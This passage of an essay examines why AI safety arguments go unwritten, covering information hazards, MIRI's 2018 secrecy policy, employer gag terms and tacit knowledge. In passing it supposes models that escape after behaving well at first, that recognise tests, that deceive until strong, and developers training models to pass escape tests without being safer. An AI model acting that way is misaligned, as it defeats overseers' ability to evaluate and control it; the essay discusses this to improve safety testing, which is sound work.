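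His other reasons were that writing for the public made him clarify his thinking and brought better feedback from well-informed people. He also sympathised with his younger self, who had been frustrated that he couldn't learn how important institutions thought. He wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all substantive conversations took place offline.

Several readers thought Karnofsky had focused too much on what his own organisation gained from publishing. One said its reports had saved them months of repeating research. Another argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, publishing benefits it less and everyone else more. If that's right, the people whose reasoning would help readers most have the weakest private reasons to write it down. Karnofsky's experience is good evidence of how much feedback an established organisation can expect from strangers,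 but weak evidence of how much those strangers learned, which he couldn't easily observe.

### What fellowships ask for

A funder or employer could fix Ana's problem by paying for her 20 hours. *Research Debt* argued in 2017 that the lack of such support was holding explanation back. It suggested that researchers mainly didn't think explanation was worth taking energy away from getting new results, and that most good researchers probably didn't want their work to look difficult. It also suggested that many people would like to explain research for a living, but had no career path and worked in a field that didn't see explanation as a real contribution.

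Recent AI safety fellowships do reward clear writing to some extent. In 2025, Neel Nanda asked applicants to one programme at MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with experienced researchers, to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and then send him a write-up and an executive summary of what they had learned (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*). About 32 people would get a place in a paid five-week exploration phase, and about eight of them would go on to a 12-week research phase and write a paper under his supervision. Applicants who explained things badly would presumably struggle, but they were explaining their own new findings, which is different from writing up an argument that specialists already accept.

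According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, applicants to other parts of the programme may also have to provide writing samples or complete interviews, work tests or coding assessments, depending on the mentor. OpenAI expects its safety fellows to produce a substantial research output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. A careful public account of an existing argument might qualify as a paper, but someone choosing a project from those examples would more likely run an experiment.

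MATS introduced a track for autumn 2026 on founding organisations and building the field, which may suit explanatory work better. Fellows receive $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. At 40 hours a week, the stipend for 20 hours of writing comes to a little under $600. A fellow could interview Ana, write up what she says, and ask her to check it.

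## Arguments withheld on purpose

Ana would leave some of her test design unpublished even if someone paid for her time. She cut a list of cues in the simulated network from the public version because a developer could misuse it, and she also cut the paragraph about another company's unreleased model. She deleted a guess about next year's models because she didn't want people quoting it back at her, and a story because someone had told it to her in confidence. These are ordinary reasons to withhold details, but they rarely justify withholding a whole argument.

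### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He also distinguished several ways information can do harm, and how much an author has to leave out depends largely on which of them applies.

Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. An author can usually remove the data and keep the argument. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to help an attacker. A capable physicist who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, so removing the details doesn't help. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public, which saves an attacker from having to search for it. Bostrom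 noted that the better defenders get at focusing on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy.

Ana's list of cues is a data hazard. Suppose the escape route in her test is always a backup server with the same name. A developer who knew the name could train a model to leave that server alone, and the model would pass without being any safer. Ana can share the name only with whoever runs the test and still publish her argument that a network without an exit provides little evidence about a careful model, since readers don't need the name to assess that argument.

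Sceptics sometimes want details that would be dangerous to publish. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, pointed out in 2025 that a fully detailed case for catastrophe from AI could itself be dangerous. An exact account of how an AI system would kill billions of people would be close to a plan for doing it. Suppose the argument has five steps, and the fourth is a method for making a pathogen. The author can write that experts consider the fourth step feasible, but a reader who doubts it can't check. The author is right to withhold the method, but the reader can still reasonably doubt the conclusion. The other four steps, which might concern how companies compete or how well people supervise AI systems, may contain nothing that would help an attacker.

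Hiding an idea can also backfire. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to conceal it may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. When the danger comes from people having only part of the information, the best response may be to publish more.

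### MIRI's 2018 policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, withheld much more than details. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then led it, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

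MIRI called its work "deconfusion", which roughly means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Its staff thought it very hard to predict what else the resulting insights might make possible. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. If MIRI's insights turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

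The worry also affected how people thought. According to MIRI, many of its researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. When the institute set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that ideas would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. These are the researchers' own impressions, and nobody seems to have compared the quality of their work with and without this confidentiality.

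Soares also thought early results weren't much use to outsiders. He compared them to the journals of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably skip the journals and wait for the equations. MIRI's researchers expected to make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

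These reasons support different amounts of secrecy. The fear of helping AI developers could justify withholding a finished idea, possibly for many years. Thinking freely only requires a promise not to publish without a further decision, which could come a month later. The effort of explaining an idea is a reason not to spend weeks on a paper, but it doesn't justify withholding rough notes that already exist.

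The fear of helping developers also depended on when people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. MIRI acknowledged that the danger was smaller if existing deep-learning methods were already close to producing AGI, because new theory would have little time to influence them. Soares didn't want to rely on a policy that was safe only if AGI was close, since people at the institute disagreed about when it would arrive. By the same reasoning, anyone who comes to expect AGI soon should become more willing to publish this kind of theoretical work.

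Soares said that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why", and that he wasn't offering an argument that should persuade any rational person to do the same. The announcement made the policy public and sketched the reasons for it, but readers couldn't reconstruct the whole case.

### What critics said, and what MIRI did next

MIRI itself listed substantial drawbacks to withholding its research. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from outsiders, and raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. Releasing results later would also leave other people less time to build on them, and they might waste effort rediscovering them in the meantime.

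Readers discussed the policy in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the announcement. Ben Pace thought closed research was a very bad way to build a field but made sense for an institute that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone the idea. He added that having to keep what you think about separate from what you discuss has a real downside.

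Donald Hobson was worried about people who had not yet entered the field. A student who might join MIRI in five years would probably be reading its existing work already, and could spend those years thinking along the right lines. He suggested that researchers put material online once they understood an area well enough to be confident it was safe. If a formal paper took too long, rough notes would be enough for dedicated readers. This seems a good answer to the argument that explaining takes too much work, though it doesn't help with ideas whose consequences are still unclear.

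TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Duplication can be useful, however. In the same discussion, John Maxwell described how NASA has three independent teams write the same software, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and suggested that AI safety might benefit from several independent teams too. But NASA catches mistakes by comparing the three results, which safety teams can't do if they never see each other's work.

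In December 2020 the institute reported limited progress on the research directions it had been keeping private, and said its research leaders were looking for more promising ones. It later turned to public persuasion, though it had said in 2018 that this was not its aim. Its 2024 communications strategy was to convince governments to stop development of the most advanced AI systems, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

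MIRI's central argument doesn't depend on secret information. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentary by an outsider, summarizes it in three steps: people will develop AI that is more capable than humans and pursues goals autonomously, those goals won't match human goals closely enough, and the result will be some kind of doom. The commentator finds this compelling but wishes MIRI would put more effort into explaining its thinking to other alignment researchers, who mostly consider doom much less likely.

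Some of that disagreement is hard to settle in public. According to the same commentary, researchers have very different detailed models of how AGI would work, and some of the systems they imagine would be much easier to align than others. Researchers say little about these models because they don't want to help anyone build AGI, which "massively hampers the alignment discussion". The three steps are public, but judging how likely the second one is may require details that specialists prefer not to discuss.

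### What outsiders can infer from silence

A group with a powerful but dangerous argument will keep quiet about it, but a group that has found nothing, or that enjoys feeling it has exciting secrets, may also keep quiet. Suppose an outsider thinks a group's secret argument is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the group would withhold it in either case, she learns nothing from its silence and should stay at 50%. Now suppose she thinks half of the groups with strong arguments would withhold them, compared with nine in ten of those with weak ones. She should then lower her estimate of the chance that the argument is strong to about 36%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36. The numbers are invented, but they show why withholding an argument shouldn't count in its favour.

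When a group withholds an argument, its members may not notice that the argument is weak, because the critics most likely to find a flaw never see it. Members may also have selfish reasons to keep it hidden. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that people in secretive cultures gain status from access to deeper secrets, so they naturally see publication as a danger. Bostrom also described a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will wear down fragile norms of seeking and reporting the truth.

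Publishing a pathogen's genetic sequence can be dangerous even when someone withholds it out of vanity. But a group can often let people check its reasoning without publishing all of it. A researcher who expects AGI soon might publish her forecast, estimate how much of it depends on technical ideas she won't share, and explain the rest in full. Readers could then decide how much to discount the hidden part. She could also show the technical ideas to an outside expert who has promised confidentiality. This check is more useful if the expert initially disagrees with her and is free to say publicly that the hidden part failed to persuade him.

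### What employers restrict

Employers have their own reasons for secrecy. Bostrom also counted the risk that a rival will obtain a firm's intellectual property as an information hazard, though the harm falls on the firm. He noted that even a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is. When a company calls something too dangerous to publish, it matters whether the danger is to the company or to other people. Publishing a cheaper training method might lose the company its lead, but publishing a failed safety test might protect the public while embarrassing the company.

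Companies restrict what staff can publish mainly through confidentiality terms, which cover information that isn't public, and non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism. Suppose Ben leaves his company and wants to explain why the self-copying trials in its published safety report are weak evidence. Under a confidentiality agreement, he can publish an argument that relies only on the report, but he can't mention later trials that the company kept private. A non-disparagement agreement could stop him from publishing even that argument.

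In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Within days OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested equity and would remove the terms from its standard exit documents. It also released former employees from the terms, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Their confidentiality obligations remained. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent had no criticism of the company or weren't allowed to voice it.

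In October 2024 Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. A company researcher not bound by such terms can usually argue from published material but still needs permission to use internal results.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from preventing or punishing certain disclosures of internal information by some employees. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single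 incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

These provisions do little to make arguments public. They cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may not be protected. They protect reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem, but not posts on LessWrong containing the same information. Most unwritten arguments don't concern a specific danger or a broken rule, so the provisions wouldn't apply to them. For example, Ben might think that his company's main research programme rests on a mistake.

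### Joint letters from employees

Employees may feel safer speaking together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms and to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information about risks when other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Readers could assess that argument. But the signatories said much less about why they themselves were worried about the dangers of AI, up to and including human extinction. They mostly pointed out that companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged these dangers.

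Company employees issued another joint statement in July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Any such letter can include only reasons that all the signatories accept and are free to state. Suppose Ana signs a call for slower development because she distrusts the tests, and Ben signs it because he has seen an internal result that he can't describe. Their signatures show that two informed people support the call, but nobody can check either reason from the letter. Signatories could preserve more of their reasoning if each published a paragraph on what persuaded them and said whether they had left anything out because it was confidential.

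### Fear of a permanent record

People also keep quiet to protect themselves. Thrasymachus, the user who defended private drafts, preferred to have friends catch his embarrassing mistakes before they went permanently on record. He pointed out that critics had inferred serious faults in members of the community from their offhand remarks. Karnofsky similarly complained about people quoting his organisation in bad faith.

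Sometimes the topic alone is enough to damage a reputation. Bostrom observed that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, because working on them could make the academics look unsound too. Explaining the silence can be just as awkward. A student who hopes to advise governments can't easily say that she is hiding her views on a subject, because that would reveal that she has something to hide.

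This fear can justify withholding a name or waiting until a draft is less rough, but it rarely justifies withholding the argument. Ana could publish under a pseudonym, or let a colleague present the argument as his own view if he agrees with it. Readers would lose the assurance of knowing who she is, which matters much more if they have to rely on her experience than if they can check each step.

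Ana's guess about next year's models is different, because much of its value comes from being recorded. If she writes it down with a date and a probability, people can later check how good her judgement was. Public mistakes can be useful in this way. A commenter on a 2019 LessWrong post about AI forecasts returned six years later to admit having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. Anyone reading the thread can now see the original reasoning and what was wrong with it. If the commenter had kept the opinion private, there would probably be no record that it had changed.

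### Things said in confidence

People share more when they trust their listeners not to repeat it, so breaking a confidence can hurt the speaker and discourage later conversations in the field. But a promise of confidence often covers less than people assume. Under the Chatham House Rule, which many policy meetings use, participants may repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it or who was there.

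The rule fails when the content identifies the speaker. Suppose Ben tells Ana at dinner that a model at his company behaved well for the first hour of a trial and tried to escape in the second. Only a few people could know that, so removing his name wouldn't protect him. Ana can still publish the general point that short trials may miss a model that waits before misbehaving, because she could have reached it without his story. If she isn't sure how much of the point came from him, she should ask him first. If he won't let her use the story, she has to present the point as a possibility, even though she knows of a case where it happened.

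## Judgement that its holders cannot fully state

Ana couldn't write down how she picks out the logs in which a model treated its situation as a test, even with permission to publish, plenty of time and nothing to hide. Collins's fieldwork on lasers is the classic evidence that scientists have knowledge they can't fully state, though it also shows how easily people can mistake secrecy for a skill that can't be put into words.

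### Copying the TEA laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The hard part was passing an even electrical discharge through the gas without arcing. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) asked how other laboratories learned to build one.

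In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later visited five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. He traced where each laboratory got its information and compared that with whether its laser worked, which nobody could dispute. He didn't assign some groups to learn from papers and others from people, so the study wasn't a controlled experiment.

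Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Middlemen were no help unless they had built a laser themselves. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he added that scientists couldn't tell whether they had the skill until they tried to build the laser, and that some failed even when a successful builder seemed to share everything freely.

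One design needed electrodes with a particular curve. The laboratory that supplied the design sent others the equations for the curve and gave them the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both had complete success. The equations were explicit, but the learners most needed to know how little precision mattered, and their source apparently didn't know that either.

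Some of the failures also came from secrecy, because people chose not to write down things they could have. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done the work but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. Competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Collins also acknowledged that a new experimental field was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge, and that someone might one day build the laser from publications alone. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers. One American group that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

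A later case involved less secrecy and shows more clearly what a visit can add. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists in Glasgow tried to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, a measure of how long a crystal rings when struck. A Moscow team had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, and nobody in the West could match them. In 1998 members of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week with them. The Glasgow team finally measured a Q above 100 million in June 1999, when he came back.

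Much of what the visitor taught the Glasgow team is easy to write down now that someone has noticed it. He hung the crystal on a very short thread. He pumped out less air before exploratory runs, which halved the waiting time. When several runs gave the same low value, he kept making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow team would have been tempted to accept the result. Other parts are harder to put into words. The Russians had already published that the thread needs a film of fat, but nobody could describe the right amount. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose, and the Glasgow physicists found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin.

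Collins suggested that authors at least report how hard a result was to get. They might say that it took 17 months and 165 runs the first time, and that a new sample now takes about seven. This wouldn't teach anyone the skill, but a reader who had failed 20 times would know not to give up yet. Ana could similarly report how many labelled logs she studied before her verdicts became reliable, and how often she still gets one wrong.

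### How researchers learn taste

Research taste is the judgement a researcher uses to pick promising problems and methods. Neel Nanda, in *My research process* (2025), extends the term to any open-ended decision in a project, such as whether a strange result deserves a week's attention. He thinks people mostly learn taste, though talent helps, and that they learn its components in different ways.

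One component is a conceptual framework. In mechanistic interpretability, this includes how language models process text, the field's main results, and what each technique can reveal. Newcomers can learn much of this from papers, along with the field's open questions. Much of the framework can also be written as rules, such as a warning that a certain method often gives misleading results. Another component is intuition, such as the feeling that an anomaly is important or that an explanation is too simple. Nanda thinks intuition develops slowly through repeated examples and feedback.

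Nanda compares learning this kind of judgement to training a neural network, which starts out bad and needs a lot of data. Researchers get little data from their own projects because each takes so long, but a mentor can supply more. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, a student should predict the answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, she should find out what the mentor noticed, then repeat the reasoning in her own words and ask what she has missed. Nanda calls this paraphrasing one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

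The exercise can also help the mentor put her judgement into words. Suppose Ana's colleague predicts that she will flag log 12 because its file listing is so tidy, but she doesn't. When he asks why, she realises that the model reread its instructions in nearly every log she has flagged, but not in this one. She had never mentioned this because she didn't know she was using it. They now have a rule they can test on logs neither has seen. If it picks out only half of the logs Ana would flag, the colleague still has to learn to recognise the others from examples.

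People learn faster when they find out sooner whether they were right. Nanda says that feedback on the design of an experiment often arrives within minutes or days, while feedback on the choice of a problem can take months or years. A fellow in a 12-week research phase at MATS who gets a result every two days will see about 40 results, but she may well leave before finding out whether the project was worth choosing. Her mentor can give an opinion much sooner, but then she is learning to predict her mentor, who may be wrong.

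This also makes it hard to tell from fellows' later success whether such programmes teach taste. The few people who reach the research phase of Nanda's programme and later write good papers may have arrived with good judgement, or their mentor may have steered them to good problems. A better test would be to have everyone who starts the exploration phase rank a set of project proposals before and after the programme, then compare their rankings with how the projects turned out. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could do the same as a comparison group.

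Nanda also warns that people generally become convinced of their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct. He recommends that they write down predictions, pursue the idea, and see where it fails. This advice is hard to follow when the prediction is about an AI system that nobody has built yet.

### Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin"

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that he had failed several times to produce a well-organised version. He explained that readers have different reasons for thinking humanity would survive, each wants a different point addressed first, and some get loudly upset if he starts elsewhere. He gave up and published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because he saw the alternative as publishing nothing.

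Yudkowsky could state the points but couldn't find an order that suited everyone, so this difficulty has little to do with knowledge that can't be stated. In conversation he could have asked each person what they believed and started there. He also left out some of the argument, referring readers elsewhere if they didn't already know why a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and why most goals would give it reasons to acquire power.

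Yudkowsky's central argument is roughly that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a serious mistake with an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. They can't let the system attempt lethal actions and correct it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He doubts that it will, because training a system to score well on some measure doesn't give it the goal of scoring well. His main example is evolution, which selected humans very strictly for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. He adds that nobody knows how to look inside a system and check what its goals are, and that a deceptive one could behave well until it was strong enough to stop.

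Someone can dispute each of these steps, so this part of the essay is reasonably legible. The final points, about the field itself, are less legible. Yudkowsky says that his ability to notice such problems without anyone arguing him into it is "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery", and that he doesn't know how to train it in others. In his view, reading the list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. He notes that apparently nobody else had done so, although he had been busy with other things for about five years. He says others may have had the knowledge but been unable to write clearly, though he isn't very hopeful about that.

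How strong this silence is as evidence depends on why people were silent. Suppose 20 other researchers could have written the list, and each independently had a 90% chance of not doing so. All 20 would stay silent only about 12% of the time, so silence would be fairly strong evidence that no such group existed. But if there was a 90% chance that one shared reason held all of them back, they would all stay silent at least 90% of the time, and silence would be very weak evidence.

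Researchers had shared reasons for staying silent. One commenter had avoided discussing "pivotal acts", Yudkowsky's term for drastic steps that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. This person feared giving bad actors ideas and assumed that people better at the subject were already considering it in private. Another commenter noted that researchers who expect AI to advance gradually might see no need for a single pivotal act. Their silence would then result from a disagreement about the future and be weak evidence about their ability. Many researchers may also have left the writing to Yudkowsky, who was already the best-known writer on the subject.

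Christiano replied that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's list, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the idea that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky does allow in his list that weaker systems can provide information, so the two disagree mainly about how much of that information still holds for stronger ones.

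Christiano also rejected the inference from other researchers' silence. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, collecting points people had already made, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise writing it. As a counterexample, he cited a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. He said the report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten overlapped with those.

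This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody else could have written such a list. It's less conclusive about whether the field was working on the right problems, since Yudkowsky could reply that the other difficulties matter less, and deciding whether they do takes the judgement in dispute. Christiano also left much unwritten, saying that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. Yudkowsky had spent part of 2021 debating such questions with Christiano and others, and the two still differed greatly. But most of what separated them in this exchange was argument that neither had fully written out, so the exchange is only weak evidence that either had an insight he couldn't express.

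### Dai on legible and illegible problems

People can sometimes turn an intuition into an argument years after they start acting on it. In November 2025 Dai tried to work out why he felt bad when he heard that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He woke up one morning with an explanation, and realised that it had probably been guiding his choice of problems all along.

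His explanation concerned legible problems, by which he meant problems that company leaders and policymakers understand. Leaders tend to hold back a system only for problems they understand, so solving those can lead to earlier deployment and leave less time to solve the obscure ones.

Suppose, for example, that researchers would solve the legible problems in six years and an obscure one in ten. Companies deploy once the legible problems are solved, which is four years too early. If a researcher speeds up work on the legible problems by two years, companies deploy after four years, which is six years too early. If she instead gets leaders to understand the obscure problem, they wait the full ten years, even if she does nothing to solve it. This is why Dai thinks making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

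The most common objection was that leaders wouldn't wait. One commenter pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If companies will deploy after five years whatever happens, solving the legible problems in four only helps, and explaining the obscure one doesn't help by itself. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever safety problems do delay deployment. He suggested, for example, that most companies wouldn't release a model that helped people build bioweapons on demand.

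Others questioned whether obscure problems deserve more attention. One reader suspected that many are neglected "for good reason". Another argued that problems tend to become legible when researchers can demonstrate them in experiments, which is also when they become easier to solve. If so, the best time to work on a danger may be just before it becomes real, when everyone can see it. This is plausible for a model that lies in tests, but less so for some of the problems listed in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, such as the risk that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values, which may not show up in any experiment beforehand.

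Readers kept asking for examples, and at first Dai avoided giving any in the post. He expected most people to misunderstand an illegible problem or dismiss it as unreal, which would distract from his general point. More writing may not help if readers don't share the judgement that makes the problem look serious.

The post also showed that others had already had similar ideas without writing them down. A member of the LessWrong team called it a simple and obvious argument that they had never heard, though they had heard similar considerations in conversations about particular jobs and techniques. Another commenter thought that many safety researchers were already acting on the idea, and that a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris contained its core. Dai thought it "crazy" that nobody had yet written down something so simple. This case differs from Yudkowsky's because Dai's intuition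 turned out to contain an argument that strangers could attack, and they did so within days.

One commenter, who was giving up a good deal of income to work on obscure problems, asked how anyone could tell who was doing worthwhile work and who was wasting their time.

### Skill or mere conviction

When someone still can't state an argument after years of trying, the argument is sometimes weak, as a sceptic would suspect, but people with a real skill can also give bad reasons for what they do. One builder of a working laser told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked, and that they contradicted each other.

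The laser builder could settle any doubts by switching the laser on. When scientists dispute what the right result is, they face what Collins calls the experimenters' regress. They need to know the right result to tell who did the experiment properly, but they can only get that result from a properly done experiment. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees an underlying tension between the realism in Collins's account of tacit knowledge and the constructivism elsewhere in his work. The tension affects Ana's case because calling her judgement "knowledge" assumes there is a fact she gets right, whereas the regress suggests that scientists may have to settle a dispute without an agreed way to check.

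People's confidence in a judgement they can't fully explain doesn't settle whether it is right. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were genuine, though they hadn't seen a high measurement. They later struggled for three weeks with a crystal that the Russian visitor had left behind, and he then told them it wasn't as good as he had said. Collins remarks that if the claim had been paranormal, people would have treated this sequence of events as nearly disproving it. The physicists kept their trust and turned out to be right, but at the time an outsider would have had trouble telling that trust from gullibility.

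Predictions are the best test of such judgement when someone can check them. Suppose Ana flags four of 50 logs as ones where the model treated the task as a test, and people who don't know her choices later find five such logs. If three of her four are among the five, she probably has some skill, since random choices would do that well only about once in 500 attempts. The test doesn't require her to explain her choices, though a single set of 50 logs could be unusual.

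Agreement among experts is weaker evidence and easy to overstate. If two people each flag four of the 50 logs at random, they will give the same verdict on about 85% of them, because both leave most logs unflagged. The number of logs that both flag is a better measure, since random choices would overlap on only about a third of a log on average. Even a large overlap means little if one of them trained the other, or if both learned from the same drafts and lunch conversations, because they could share a mistake.

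Teaching provides another check. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford, on an American crystal and with no Russian present. This showed that the skill didn't depend on the visitor or his materials. If Ana trains a colleague, he should likewise get better at predicting what later checks find. She may have taught him a prejudice if he only gets better at predicting what she will say.

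Yudkowsky claims to see what others miss, but by his own account he tried very hard to replace himself and failed, which counts against the claim on the teaching test. He may be a poor teacher, or the ability may be rare, or he may overestimate it. He also claimed that he can instantly point out gaping holes in every candidate plan for surviving AI, and a version of this claim can be tested. Someone could collect untried alignment proposals, ask Yudkowsky and several others to predict separately how each would fail, and then run the experiments. If his predictions were good, that would be a reason to take his other judgements more seriously, but experiments on current systems can't reproduce the failures he fears most, which he expects to appear only once a system is dangerous.

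## What newcomers, outsiders and the field lose

Suppose Maya, a student in a city with no AI safety researchers, designs her own self-copying test. She has read Ana's five published pages but not the comments on the draft. Like Ana, she gives the model one chance to escape in each trial. After three months she emails her results to Ben, who replies within an hour that a patient model would have let that chance go by, the same comment he wrote in the margin of Ana's draft a year ago.

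Maya might have changed her design before she started if she had known one sentence's worth of information. If 20 students make the same mistake, they spend a combined five years of work on it, though they presumably learn something. Contacts would have helped Maya, but not reliably, since even Dai heard about two important drafts only by accident.

Some evidence suggests that newcomers repeat work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that recent trainees in mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. But academics had already published those methods, whereas Maya had no text to find. The complaint also comes without figures. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that fail because of an unwritten objection that specialists already knew,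 so that harm is plausible but undocumented.

Newcomers may also pick up a conclusion without its reasons. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who skim the material for a reading group, or notice that they are confused, and leave believing the conclusions anyway. This deference becomes a problem when circumstances change. If Maya's only reason for believing that a network without an exit makes a bad test is that people in Berkeley say so, she will also reject such a test when somebody uses it to catch reckless models, even though it can do that well.

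The same text raises the possibility that people can do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. This seems right for an engineer who maintains the software that runs the trials, but less convincing for someone who chooses which trials to run.

Contacts also affect who gets a job. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to choose someone he already knows, because he has to check a stranger from scratch. This puts Maya at a disadvantage however good she is. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone with more than 20 years in public health says several people told them that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. The writer responds that public health workers constantly make decisions under great uncertainty.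 This is one person's account, but it shows how a field can turn away experience it might need.

### Arguments that outsiders have only heard about

A policy official hears from a friend that specialists consider a company's self-copying trials nearly worthless. She can write in her briefing only that some experts have doubts, and she can't answer when the company asks which experts and why. If she had been able to read Ana's argument, she could have looked up whether the simulated network had an exit.

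Navaie cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include judging a claim by its method and not by the authority of whoever makes it. The official can't follow that norm, because she has only the claimant's authority to go on. Sometimes even an author has little else to go on. One forum user recalled challenging a piece about AI that claimed, without a source, that something was increasing. The writer admitted having no good data beyond some surveys, but kept the claim unchanged, trusting a senior person at Anthropic to know the state of the field.

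Critics also have to work from what people have published. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed the tacit assumptions behind arguments that AI threatens human existence. A safety researcher can answer such a review by saying that specialists dropped the published version of an argument years ago and have a better one. The researcher may be right, but the critic has no reason to believe this until the researcher writes the better version down.

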